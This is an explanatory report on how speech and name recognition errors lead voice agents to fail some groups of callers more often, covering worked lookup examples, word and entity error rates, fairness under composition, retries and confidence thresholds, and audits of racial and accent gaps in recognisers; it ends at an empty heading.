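# How speech and name recognition errors lead AI agents to treat people unequally

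## How a voice agent turns speech into action

A voice agent is a computer system that takes spoken requests, keeps track of a task, and responds with speech or with an action, such as rebooking a flight or changing an entry in a customer database. *Voice Agents* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, uses a similar definition. Telephone customer service is one of the main uses. A voice agent has to turn sound into words before it can act, and it makes more mistakes with some accents, dialects and names than with others. It may therefore refuse or delay some groups of callers more often, even if it applies the same rules to everyone.

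The perception layer is the part of an agent that turns sound into text, or into a model's internal representation of the words. In many agents this layer is automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that converts speech to text.

### One call, step by step

Suppose a customer named Anya Kovacs phones an online shop because she has moved. The shop resembles the simulated one in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents through written conversations. It has a database of 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and tools, which are small programs the agent uses to read or change the database. The call is invented, but "Anya" and "Kovacs" both come from the lists of names that *τ-bench* used to fill its database.

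1. Audio. The telephone line carries Kovacs's voice together with the noise around her. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, a spoken successor to the same test, imitate this step with background noise, lost fragments of sound and the compression of an ordinary phone line.
2. Recognition. Kovacs says: "Hi, this is Anya Kovacs. I moved to a new apartment last week and need to change my delivery address." The recogniser gets every word right except the surname, for which it writes "Novak".
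3. Language model. A large language model reads the transcript and its instructions and chooses the next step. It has to identify the caller first, so it asks for her zip code, which the recogniser transcribes correctly.
4. Tool call. The model issues a command, `find_user_id_by_name_zip`, with the name Anya Novak and the zip code. No customer matches, and the tool returns an error.
5. Database change. There is none. The command that would store the new address, `modify_user_address`, has to wait until the agent knows whose address it is.
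6. Spoken reply. Speech synthesis turns the model's written answer into audio. The agent regrets that it cannot find the account and cannot change the address.

Everything after the recogniser worked correctly. The model asked for the right details, called the right tool and followed its agent policy, the rules for what an agent should do. The retail policy of Yao and colleagues requires the agent to find the customer's record by email, or by name and zip code, at the start of every conversation, even if the caller has already given a user ID. Before it changes the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. The later version of the policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) adds that the agent should deny requests that break the rules. These rules help keep strangers from redirecting Kovacs's parcels, but they also let one wrong surname block every later step.

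Xu and colleagues use the term "commitment boundary" for the point at which a provisional interpretation becomes stored information, a plan or an executable request. Kovacs's call crosses this boundary between steps 3 and 4, when "Novak" goes from a guess to a search term. Before then, the agent could have checked the name by reading it back to her.

After the refusal, the agent can still ask Kovacs to spell her surname. Ray and colleagues instruct their agents to do this, but identifying the caller remained the main obstacle in the failed calls they examined. Spelling helps only if the agent asks for it, the recogniser gets the letters right, and the model uses the corrected name in a new lookup.

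Searching by email would still require Kovacs to get her surname across, because the program Yao and colleagues used to generate their customers builds each email address from the first name, the surname and four digits. The policy also doesn't clearly let the agent transfer her to a human. It allows a transfer only when a request is outside what the agent can do, and the agent can change an address.

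### Cascade, hybrid and speech-to-speech systems

The agent in this example is a cascade system, with a separate recogniser, language model and synthesiser. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026), a test of complete voice agents, compares this design with two others. In a hybrid system, a language model takes in audio directly and a separate synthesiser produces the speech. In a speech-to-speech system, one model takes in and produces audio, and it may also write text to call tools.

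| Task | Cascade | Hybrid | Speech-to-speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the words from the sound | Speech recogniser | Audio language model | Single speech model |
| Choosing a step and calling tools | Text language model | The same audio language model | The same speech model |
| Speaking the reply | Speech synthesiser | Speech synthesiser | The same speech model |
| Example from EVA-Bench | Whisper, Qwen3.5-27B and Voxtral | Ultravox-Realtime | GPT-Realtime-1.5 |

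In a cascade, the language model receives only the transcript, which leaves out the caller's accent and tone of voice. Xu and colleagues list this loss as a drawback of the design, along with delay and the spread of early errors to later stages. But a cascade also produces intermediate outputs that make errors easier to locate. For example, anyone with the log of Kovacs's call can find the wrong name, "Novak", in the transcript. A hybrid or speech-to-speech system may not transcribe the caller's speech, in which case the wrong name may first appear in the tool call.

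Such systems can still get words wrong in much the same way. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) tested four models that take in audio and answer in text. Billa built a matching cascade for three of them by joining the recogniser Whisper to the same language model that the audio model contains, so the two systems in each pair differed only in how they handled sound. One model, Ultravox, behaved almost like its cascade. When both misclassified a news story, they chose the same wrong category 96% of the time. Most of these shared errors followed a correct transcription, so they came from the language model. Other shared errors began with a misrecognised word. In one quiz question, both systems mistook "mountie" for "Amante", lost the clue to Canada and answered New York City instead of Toronto.

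Billa also looked inside Ultravox and a second model, Qwen2-Audio. The words of the transcript appeared in the intermediate layers, and the models depended on this internal text to do the tasks. Qwen2-Audio matched its cascade less closely than Ultravox did. The tasks were short classification problems rather than phone calls, but the results give reason to speak of a perception layer even in models without a separate recogniser.

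### Word error rate and key entities

Researchers usually score a recogniser by its word error rate (WER). They start from a reference transcript, which is the correct text of what the speaker said, and align the recogniser's output with it. Then they count the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I), and divide by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

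Kovacs's request has 20 words, and the recogniser substituted one of them. Its WER is (1 + 0 + 0) / 20, or 5%. That is a respectable figure. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, measured between 5.8% and 9.1% for two audio models on synthetic voices in six accents. (WER can also exceed 100%, because insertions count. A third model in the same study reached 116% on Indian English voices; it sometimes answered a question instead of transcribing it.)

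If the recogniser had instead written the surname correctly but dropped "a", "and" and "delivery", the WER would be three times as high, at 15%, but the lookup would succeed. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) contains a similar pair of transcripts. One has many errors in filler words but keeps its meaning, while the other has a lower WER but a single substitution that ruins a name or other essential detail. The formula gives every error the same weight, so in an example from *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026), WER is the same whether a recogniser turns "Patrick" into "Patricia" or "playing". "Patricia" is the better guess grammatically, but it is no better for finding Patrick's account.

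Names are rare, so averaging over long recordings further hides how often a recogniser gets them wrong. In the dictation test in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026), names made up 183 of 10,776 words. The recogniser with the largest gap between names and other words wrote names correctly 9.7 percentage points less often, which added only about 0.2 percentage points to its word error rate.

A key entity is a name, address, date, code or number without which the agent cannot complete a task, such as the surname in an account lookup. Bogavelli and colleagues give the example of a confirmation code with one wrong character, which scores almost perfectly on WER but is useless. Some researchers therefore score entities separately. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses an entity error rate, which counts a name as correct only if all its words are correct. Kovacs gave one name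 and the recogniser got half of it wrong, so her request has an entity error rate of 100%. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) proposes a privacy measure for finding out whether a name has leaked. It counts substitutions and deletions within names but ignores insertions, so it suits account lookups less well, since an extra word in a name can also make a search fail.

### Testing a part and testing the whole

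A WER test is a component benchmark, which tests one part of an agent on its own. A whole-pipeline evaluation runs the complete agent and scores what it did. The usual score is task completion, the share of attempts that leave the records in the correct final state. Yao and colleagues compute it by comparing the database at the end of a conversation with the single correct outcome. Kovacs's call fails because her old address is still in the database. This measure also has a gap, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent that made the right change without asking for confirmation would break the policy but could still pass.

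Ray and colleagues argue that separate tests of recognition, dialogue tracking and tool use cannot capture a failed call of this kind. Sierra, the company that developed the test, explains in its introduction, *τ-voice*, that "each step looks fine in isolation". This overstates the problem for Kovacs's first attempt, because a recognition test that scored surnames would have caught the error. But it could not have shown whether the agent would ask her to spell the name and then use the spelling correctly, and those two steps decide whether she gets her address changed.

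A group gap is the difference in an error or success rate between two groups, and its size depends on which rate is measured. For example, two groups of callers might all make 20-word requests, each with one word wrong in the transcript. In the first group the error always falls on a word like "a", and in the second it always falls on the surname. The gap in WER is zero. But if the agent allows no second attempt, every call in the first group succeeds and every call in the second fails, so the gap in task completion is 100 percentage points. Errors in real groups are not so completely separated, and a well-designed request for spelling could shrink the gap. Formal results on combined components cover the general case.

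### Three sources of unequal treatment

Unequal outcomes can also arise when the recogniser makes no mistake. An agent may treat speakers differently because

- it gets their words wrong;
- it has the words right but responds to a voice cue, meaning information about the speaker that the sound carries, such as accent;
- it has a correct transcript but responds to the dialect or to a name in the text.

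This report focuses on misrecognized words and discusses the other two sources for contrast. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) also separates transcription accuracy from how audio models respond to a speaker.

To test the effect of voice cues, Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues used voice cloning to produce the same questions in six English accents, with a male-sounding and a female-sounding voice for each, and collected 2,880 answers from three audio models. When another AI model compared the answers in pairs for helpfulness, answers to Eastern European-accented voices won 142 comparisons and lost 192. Eighteen human raters also ranked these answers lowest. The advice in them was less specific and less useful, although the tone was equally polite across accents.

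Transcription errors may explain part of this difference. Two of the models transcribed all six accents about equally well, but the third, LFM2-Audio, had a word error rate of 57% for Eastern European voices and 15% for southern British ones, and the overall comparisons include its answers. Its helpfulness scores also differed by 0.59 points on a five-point scale between its best and worst accents, compared with 0.14 for Qwen3-Omni, one of the two accurate transcribers. The study used only two speakers per accent, so it cannot fully separate the effect of accent from that of the individual voice or flaws in the cloning. *VIBE* (2026) avoids the cloning problem by using recorded human speech. One of the models it tested, DeSTA, gave answers that varied significantly with the speaker's accent on all five open-ended tasks.

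Evidence on dialect and names comes from written text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises an influential finding by Hofmann and colleagues that language models produced fairly positive statements about African Americans when a text named their race, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 language models pairs of texts with the same content in Standard American English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). On average, the models labelled the AAVE version professional 77 percentage points less often, and its writer hireable about 30 points less often.

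Names had much smaller effects, and in hiring the direction was reversed, with all 19 models favouring people with Black or Arab names over people with White names. The dialect experiment used only 35 pairs of texts, and its categories are specific to the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) also found covert bias in housing judgments involving Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin.

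The agent's design limits which of these sources of unequal treatment can operate. All three architectures can get words wrong, and all three can respond to a speaker's dialect or name, because a correct transcript keeps the speaker's grammar and surname. In a cascade, an accent can cause recognition errors, but the language model cannot respond to the accent itself because it has no access to the sound. A hybrid or speech-to-speech model can respond to the accent directly.

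Researchers can tell the sources apart by changing one thing at a time. In a cascade, they can replace the recogniser's output with the reference transcript and run the task again. Any part of the gap between groups that disappears was caused by recognition errors. For example, if the agent finds Kovacs's account once it has the right surname, the recogniser caused the failure. If it still serves her worse than other callers, the cause is in a later stage.

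## Why one rule can treat groups differently when recognition errors differ

An agent that looks up an account compares its database with the words the recogniser wrote, not the words the caller spoke. A simple model of such an agent has two parts. The recogniser turns a caller's details, x, into a transcript, t, and its chance of making a mistake may depend on the caller's group, g. A fixed rule then decides what to do with the transcript. Let r(t, x) be 1 if the transcript leads the agent to the caller's own account, and 0 otherwise. The caller's chance of success is

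P(success | x, g) = Σ P(t | x, g) × r(t, x)

where the sum runs over every transcript the recogniser might produce. Group appears in the recogniser's probabilities and nowhere in the rule. But if the recogniser writes "Novak" for "Kovacs" more often when the speaker belongs to one group, callers in that group reach their accounts less often. The agent doesn't need to know anyone's group for this to happen.

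Different error rates do not always produce different outcomes, because some errors fall on words the rule ignores. If the recogniser produces each possible transcript equally often for both groups, no rule that uses only the transcript can create a gap in their outcomes. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) describes a similar property, by analogy with a mathematical standard for data privacy: if a system labels people fairly and every later step uses only the label, the outcome should be fair too.

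For an agent, the "label" is the transcript of the whole call, including every field and every repeated attempt. A recogniser's error rates can differ slightly between groups on single fields but much more on whole calls.

### A worked example with two fields

Suppose a recogniser gets a field such as a surname or zip code right 95% of the time for callers in group A and 85% of the time for callers in group B. The agent needs two fields to match. If errors in the two fields are independent, the chance of getting both right is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, for group A and 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%, for group B, so the gap between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to about 18.

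If two groups have success rates a and b on each field and errors are independent, requiring a second field changes the gap between them from a − b to a² − b², which equals (a − b)(a + b). The gap therefore widens whenever the two rates add up to more than 1. Here the rates are 0.95 and 0.85, so the gap grows from 10 points to 18, and a third field at the same rates would widen it to 24. The effect is weaker if errors cluster. If a bad line garbled either both fields or neither, the gap would stay at 10 points.

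If the agent asks once more for any field it got wrong, and the two attempts are independent, a field fails only when both attempts fail. That happens 0.25% of the time in group A and 2.25% in group B, and the overall gap shrinks to about 4 points. But asking again doesn't help if the recogniser writes "Novak" every time Anya Kovacs gives her surname.

| Two required fields | Group A success | Group B success | Gap in points |
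|---|---|---|---|
| No retry | 90.25% | 72.25% | 18.00 |
| One retry per field, errors independent | 99.50% | 95.55% | 3.95 |
| One retry per field, half of errors recur | 95.06% | 85.56% | 9.50 |
| One retry per field, all errors recur | 90.25% | 72.25% | 18.00 |
| One retry per field, errors independent in A but all recur in B | 99.50% | 72.25% | 27.25 |

In the last row, the gap is wider with the retry than without it. This could happen if group A's errors come mostly from passing noise and group B's from names or pronunciations that the recogniser handles badly. Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) point out in *Ask, Don't Guess* that some errors, such as confusing words that sound alike, persist even when the speaker repeats the words in clean conditions.

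An accuracy of 85% can describe two different recognisers. One gets each caller's surname right in 85 attempts out of 100. The other always gets the surname right for 85 callers out of 100 and never for the other 15. A test that plays each name once gives both recognisers the same score, but a retry helps only with the first.

The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. With independent retries, the gap falls from 18 points to 4, but group B's failure rate rises from 2.8 times group A's to 8.9 times. The gap in points better indicates how many callers go without service, while the ratio better indicates which group they belong to.

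### Exact and approximate matching

Exact matching treats "Kovaks" and "Novak" as equally wrong. It adds no time for the caller when it works and rarely opens a stranger's account, but any error in a required field makes the lookup fail, as in the example.

Approximate matching scores how similar the transcript is to each stored record and accepts anything above a threshold, so a transcript with a small error can still match the right record. If this corrected half of the errors in each group, the gap in the example would fall to 9.5 points without any retry. But one group's errors may be near misses more often than the other's. If four fifths of group A's errors were near misses and only one fifth of group B's, success would rise to 98% for group A and 77% for group B, and the gap would widen to almost 21 points.

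Looser matching also finds more wrong records. *Through the Fairness Lens* (Shahbazi, Danevski and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods for deciding whether two records refer to the same person or thing, on eight datasets. On the two datasets about people, unfairness arose when one group was over-represented and when the names in one group resembled each other more than the names in another. Which error causes harm depends on how the match is used. A false match on a no-fly list can keep an innocent passenger off a plane, while a missed match on a list of customers who receive special offers means the customer loses the offer.

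An account lookup can miss Kovacs's account, which leaves her without service, or match the wrong one, which may put her new address on someone else's account. If many customers have similar surnames, the agent may also find several candidates and have to ask another question to choose between them, which takes time and risks another recognition error.

Overall accuracy hides these problems because nearly all possible pairs of records are non-matches, and correctly rejecting them raises a method's score. Shahbazi and colleagues found two other measures more revealing. For a phone agent, these would be the share of genuine callers whose account it finds and the share of the accounts it finds that belong to the caller.

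*Threshold-Independent Fair Matching through Score Calibration* (2024) describes how financial firms set a high matching threshold, accepting some missed matches, because wrongly merging two accounts is costly. According to the paper, moving the threshold can also change how fair the matching is, so a fairness result at one threshold may not hold at another.

### Confidence thresholds

Many recognisers attach a confidence score to their output, so an agent can act on a name when the score is high and ask again, or bring in a person, when it is low. This rule narrows the gap between groups if low scores pick out most of the errors in the worse-served group, but widens it if the recogniser often gives high scores to wrong transcriptions of that group's names. If it often gives low scores to correct transcriptions, the group's callers have to repeat things it had already got right.

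Confident errors can make a single confidence threshold work less well for some groups than for others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on five datasets of images and text, letting them decline to answer when their confidence fell below a threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five as the models answered less often, but the worst-served group usually gained less than the others. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering half the cases instead of all of them raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell, because the models were more likely to be wrong in that group when they were more confident.

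None of these tasks involved speech, and the groups were chosen to expose misleading patterns in the training data, so the figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a speech recogniser, though the same mechanism could operate there. When Jones and colleagues used models trained to be similarly accurate for every group when answering all cases, declining uncertain cases improved accuracy in every group. This suggests reducing a recogniser's accuracy gap between groups before relying on its confidence scores.

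### Retries and attempt limits

The worked example assumes that the agent knows which field was wrong, but a lookup by name and zip code often returns only "no match". If the agent then discards both fields and starts again, the gap is 6.75 points rather than 3.95 when errors are independent. If it can identify the wrong field but allows only one retry in the whole call, the gap is 5.35 points. A second retry for each field would bring the gap below one point, but only for errors that do not recur.

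Limits on attempts make it harder for strangers to guess their way into an account, but callers whose names the recogniser gets wrong use up their attempts sooner. Even callers with the same chance of success per attempt can fare differently if some make more attempts than others. Dwork and Ilvento prove this for students who apply to different numbers of colleges, and give the cost of applications as one reason the numbers differ. On the phone, a caller with an 85% chance of having a surname recognised on each attempt has a 98% chance over two independent attempts, while a caller who has to hang up after one has an 85% chance.

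Retries can also widen a gap when success rates are low, even if every attempt is independent. If two groups have success rates a and b, one retry on a single field changes the gap from a − b to (a − b)(2 − a − b), which is larger when the rates add up to less than 1. Dwork and Ilvento plot rates of 50% and 10%, which rise to 75% and 19% after two attempts. The gap grows from 40 points to 56 and stays above 40 until the ninth attempt. They also prove that another independent attempt cannot push the gap beyond the permitted difference if everyone's chance of success is at least one half, both on the attempts so far and on the new one. Tests of name recognition are needed to find out whether recognisers fall below one half on real names.

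Retries take more time, on average, for group B callers than for group A callers. With one retry per field, group A callers hear an average of 0.1 extra requests per call, and group B callers hear 0.3. If group B's errors recur on the retry, its callers spend the extra time and still fail.

A more selective agent can ask only for the words it probably got wrong. Parashar and colleagues built a system that asks speakers to repeat just the doubtful parts of a transcript. On recordings of meetings and dinner parties, this reduced word error rate by up to 24%, within a limit that counted both interruptions and repeated words. At a setting where 70% of the word fragments it flagged were real errors, the system found only 10% to 49% of all errors, depending on the recordings.

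The system's training compared transcripts from distant microphones with transcripts of the same speech from close ones, and did not count an error that appeared in both as worth asking about. This avoids pointless requests, but a surname the recogniser gets wrong even on clean audio would tend not to trigger a question. The caller would need different help, such as a request to spell the name.

### Read-back and hand-over to a person

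In a read-back, the agent repeats what it has and asks whether it is correct. This adds little after a lookup has failed, because the failure already reveals the error. A read-back helps more with details that the database cannot check. If the recogniser gets Kovacs's new street wrong, the agent can store the wrong street without any error message, and only Kovacs can notice.

Read-back therefore narrows the gap if callers catch the mistakes and the next attempt succeeds. Both conditions could fail more often in one group. Names that sound alike are hard to tell apart by ear, and the recogniser also has to transcribe the caller's correction accurately. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) studies how well people notice errors in their own transcribed speech when they hear it played back. It does not show how well non-native speakers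 and other groups would do, so it is not enough to determine whether read-back helps everyone equally.

An agent that reads back every detail delays all callers about equally. Reading back only the uncertain details is quicker on average, but most of the delay then falls on callers whose speech gets low confidence scores.

Transferring the call to a person can remove the gap in task completion if that person understands both groups equally well, but a gap in waiting time remains. In the example without retries, the agent would transfer about 10% of group A callers and 28% of group B callers. If reaching a person took ten minutes, the average extra wait would be one minute in group A and almost three in group B. Retrying before the transfer would reduce both waits if errors were independent. If errors recurred for the same callers, those callers would go through the retry and still have to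 wait in the queue, so an early transfer would be better for them.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

These rules are cases of a more general problem, which researchers call composition: whether a system made of fair parts is itself fair. Bower, Strauss and colleagues (2017), in *Fair Pipelines*, studied decisions made in sequence, such as choosing whom to interview and then whom to hire. They started from a standard called equal opportunity, under which qualified people in both groups have the same chance of a good outcome. They then let a minority group's chance be at least (1 + ε) times the majority's at the interview stage, and at least (1 + δ) times at the hiring stage. The minority's overall chance of a job is then at least (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's, under three conditions:

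- the interview rates count everyone qualified for the job, not just those with the right résumé for an interview;
- the hiring rates count only the qualified people who got an interview;
- nobody gets a job without an interview.

Bower and colleagues had deliberate boosts for a minority in mind, but disadvantages multiply in the same way. In the two-field example, group B's success rate is 0.895 times group A's on one field and 0.80 times group A's (0.895 × 0.895) on two.

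The conditions also apply to phone calls, and they show what ordinary component benchmarks can leave out. The zip code match rate has to be measured among callers whose surname already matched. If errors cluster in the same people, that rate is higher than the recogniser's overall match rate for zip codes, so multiplying the overall rates for surnames and zip codes underestimates how many callers match on both. Bower and colleagues also describe a candidate who could do the job but has a poor résumé for lack of guidance. An interview stage that is fair to people with good résumés can still be unfair to people who would do the job well. Similarly, a recogniser can have equal word error rates across groups but make more surname errors for one of them.

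Dwork and Ilvento use a different standard, individual fairness. It requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances, and it sets a maximum permitted difference for each pair of people. They prove that two decisions can each stay within this limit while requiring people to pass both exceeds it. Their condition for a violation, as in the worked example, is that the relevant success rates add up to more than 1. The proof shows only that such combinations exist. If two callers have exactly the same chance on each field, and errors are independent, requiring both fields creates no gap between them.

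Even when a component has the same average success rate for two groups, the complete agent can still treat them unequally. In another example from Dwork and Ilvento, everyone in one group has a 75% chance of success, while in the other group half the people have a 100% chance and half have 50%. Both groups average 75%. If people get two tries and need one success, the averages become 93.75% and 87.5%. If these were success rates for recognizing surnames, a test of the component would show no gap between the groups, but the complete agent would have a gap of more than six points. Dwork and Ilvento regard this partly as a technicality of group averages, because the second try brings every individual's chance closer to everyone else's, but more callers in the second group would still fail.

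Unfair steps can also offset each other and make the overall result fairer. Bower and colleagues imagine 90 majority and 10 minority applicants for two jobs. If the interview stage favours minority applicants by a factor of three and the hiring stage disfavours them by the same factor, the expected hires match the 90–10 split. In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) examined 37 machine-learning pipelines and found offsetting effects in real software. One pipeline predicted whether people were good credit risks. Without its two data-preparation steps, it gave women a favourable prediction 11.7 percentage points less often than men. With them, it favoured women by 0.5 points. One of the steps, which selects the data fields for the prediction, worked against men more often than women, offsetting bias elsewhere.

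An agent could use the same principle by offering spelling mainly to callers whose names the recogniser finds difficult. Tested alone, that feature would look like unequal treatment, but it could reduce the gap in completed calls. Such repairs have limits, as Bower and colleagues note: if only one or two minority candidates get interviews, even hiring them all may not make the result fair. Similarly, a language model that receives only "Novak" may not be able to correct a recognition error until the caller spells the name.

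Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing a system's components without understanding the whole system is not enough to tell whether the system is fair. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) provides some experimental support, though not from speech systems. In three pipelines of language-model agents, biased prompts shifted the final results in ways that each agent's behaviour on its own did not explain.

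If a phone agent follows a fixed rule, however, an auditor could calculate the completion gap without running the agent, provided that a component test recorded every required field and several attempts from the same speakers. A test that scores each recording once does not provide enough information. A language model that does not always follow its rule adds uncertainty that no test of the recogniser can capture.

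### Systems that compare people with each other

Some results on composition apply only when people compete. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) considers a company that chooses a team and later rewards its members according to how they compare with their teammates. In one example, Alice and Frank are equally qualified and each team divides a bonus of 100. Alice has an equally strong teammate and receives 35, while Frank is the strongest on his team and receives 57. Each team's division follows the fairness rule, but Alice and Frank still get very different amounts.

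An employer could exploit this by placing almost every minority employee on a team with a slightly stronger majority colleague, so that minority employees would rarely win promotion even if the teams had similar average quality. Dwork and colleagues show that audits of average team quality or average scores can miss such systematic unfairness, and that the resulting difference between similar people can be arbitrarily large.

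The result does not apply to ordinary account lookups, because whether the agent finds Kovacs does not depend on who else has called. Dwork and colleagues prove that the problem disappears when each person is scored independently of the rest of the group, as long as the initial selection is fair. Dwork and Ilvento's results on advertisers competing for one slot, and on choosing a fixed number of people, also concern competition, so they have little relevance to a single call.

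Job applicants compete with each other when an agent interviews them and passes on the best five. A recognition error can lower an applicant's score, and whether they lose a place as a result depends on the other applicants that day. Callers can also compete when an agent hands them over to staff. If many callers need a person and few staff are available, one caller's wait depends on how many others were handed over because of recognition errors.

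## Audits of speech recognition by accent, dialect and ethnicity

A lookup rule's effect on a group of callers depends first on how often the recogniser gets their words wrong. To audit this, researchers collect recordings from speakers who have stated their accent, dialect or ethnicity, and have people transcribe each one. They then run the recogniser on the same recordings, check its output against the human transcripts, and compare word error rates between groups.

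A fair comparison needs recordings that differ only in the trait under study. If one group's recordings are noisier, or its speakers older, the audit may measure the effect of noise or age instead. Auditors match the recordings on factors like these, or ask everyone to say the same sentences. They also standardise the recogniser's output and the reference transcript in the same way, so that writing "ok" for "okay" doesn't count as an error.

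### Five commercial systems in 2020

In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) audited systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used interviews with 73 Black speakers from North Carolina, Washington, DC, and Rochester, New York, and 42 white speakers from two places in California. They cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched these by length and the speaker's age and gender. This left 2,141 snippets for each group, or 19.8 hours in total.

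The average WER was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system had the lowest WER, at 27% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers, and Apple's had the highest, at 45% and 23%. Black men had an average WER of 41%, compared with 30% for Black women, 21% for white men and 17% for white women. The gap was even larger for very bad transcripts, with a WER above 50% for 23% of Black speakers' snippets and 1.6% of white speakers' snippets.

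Rochester was an exception, with a median WER of 20%, close to the 18% in Sacramento. To find out why, a linguist counted the features of African American Vernacular English per word in 150 snippets. Speakers in Rochester used the fewest and speakers in rural Princeville, North Carolina, used the most, and error rates followed the same order. This suggests that the recognisers had trouble with the dialect, which some Black speakers use much more than others. But only 13 of the speakers came from Rochester.

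The two groups also came from opposite sides of the country, so some of the gap may be regional. Koenecke and colleagues think region is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because errors rose with the density of dialect features and the two Californian sites, one urban and one rural, had similar error rates.

### Sounds and grammar

Recognisers of that period combined an acoustic model, which relates sounds to words, with a language model, which predicts which words are likely to follow each other. Koenecke and colleagues investigated each model as a possible cause of the gap.

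Vocabulary did not explain the gap in recognition errors between Black and white speakers. The vocabulary of Google's system, for example, included at least 98.7% of the words the Black speakers used and 98.6% of the words the white speakers used. The companies' language models were not public, so the researchers tested three public ones, including GPT-2, on the reference transcripts. The Black speakers' words were slightly easier for all three to predict.

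The researchers then found 206 phrases of five to eight words, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. The gap remained, with Microsoft's WER at 13% for Black speakers and 7% for white speakers, and Apple's at 28% and 12%. Since the words were identical, Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the gap came from the acoustic models, probably because they were trained on too little audio of Black speakers.

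Grammar may still contribute. The phrase "he a pastor", which one Black speaker said, was much harder for GPT-2 to predict than "he's a pastor". Tests that compare identical phrases across groups can hardly detect this problem, because a construction that only one group uses has no match in the other group's speech. Martin and Tang (2020) studied one such construction, the habitual "be", which marks a regular action, as in "she be working". They argue that fair recognisers need to account for dialect differences beyond acoustic modelling.

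In *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025) looked for the specific sounds that caused the errors. Their speakers all came from Washington State, which avoids the regional problem in the 2020 audit. There were four speakers from each of four groups: African American, Caucasian American, Chicano and Yakama (a Native American people). They said single words in the sentence "write ___ today". Across four commercial systems tested in 2022, the mean WER was 15% for Caucasian Americans, 20% for African Americans, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers.

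Two vowel patterns stood out in the errors. Recognisers wrote "cot" for "caught" when speakers pronounced the two words differently, and confused "pin" with "pen" when speakers pronounced them alike. Scott and colleagues conclude that such vowel differences cause the extra errors for African American speakers, but their counts are too small to support this. Apple's system made 1,854 errors for African American speakers, and only 13 coincided with any of the three pronunciation features in the published counts.

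The examples are still relevant to phone agents. In "write caught today", no other word helps the recogniser choose between "caught" and "cot". When a caller gives a surname on its own, the recogniser likewise has only the sound to go on.

### Recognisers with large language models

Many newer recognisers use a large language model as their decoder, the part that writes out the text. These models learn mainly from standard written English, so they might do worse with speech that departs from it. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine recognisers. One had no language model, and five had a pretrained large language model. The other three were versions of Whisper, whose decoder learns word patterns from transcripts of speech.

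The recordings came from two collections. Meta's Fair-Speech has about 26,500 recordings of commands by speakers in the United States and lists the speakers' ethnicity, age, gender and first language. The Common Voice test set has about 16,400 sentences read by volunteers, some of whom reported their accent.

Black speakers had the highest error rate in Fair-Speech with each of the nine recognisers. The table shows six of them, and its last column gives the highest error rate among seven ethnic groups divided by the lowest.

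| Recogniser | Language model | White WER | Black WER | Gap in points | Black ÷ white | Highest ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | None | 26.3% | 41.6% | 15.3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Whisper-small | Learned from transcripts | 10.5% | 18.6% | 8.1 | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | Learned from transcripts | 9.4% | 10.2% | 0.8 | 1.1 | 3.1 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | Pretrained | 7.6% | 12.1% | 4.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
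| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Pretrained | 4.9% | 11.7% | 6.8 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Pretrained | 2.8% | 8.5% | 5.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Ginjala and colleagues conclude that large language models do not amplify racial bias. They base this on the last column, where the five recognisers with such models range from 2.3 to 3.7 and the Whisper versions from 3.1 to 4.0. Comparing only Black and white speakers suggests the opposite, with ratios of 1.3 to 3.7 for the recognisers with a large language model and 1.1 to 1.8 for Whisper. The two measures give different results because Whisper did best for Asian speakers. Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 3.3% for them, far below its rates for Black and white speakers.

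Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the most accurate recogniser built on a large language model, transcribed Black speakers more accurately than any version of Whisper did, but its gain over Whisper was even larger for white speakers. The recognisers also differed in their training data and in how they processed sound, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language model.

Racial gaps also appear in unstaged conversations. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) tested four speech recognisers, two of them from Amazon, on home-care patients talking with their nurses. All four did significantly worse for Black patients than for white patients, according to a summary in *Beyond Time Saved*, an article on AI note-taking in nursing.

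### Absolute and relative gaps

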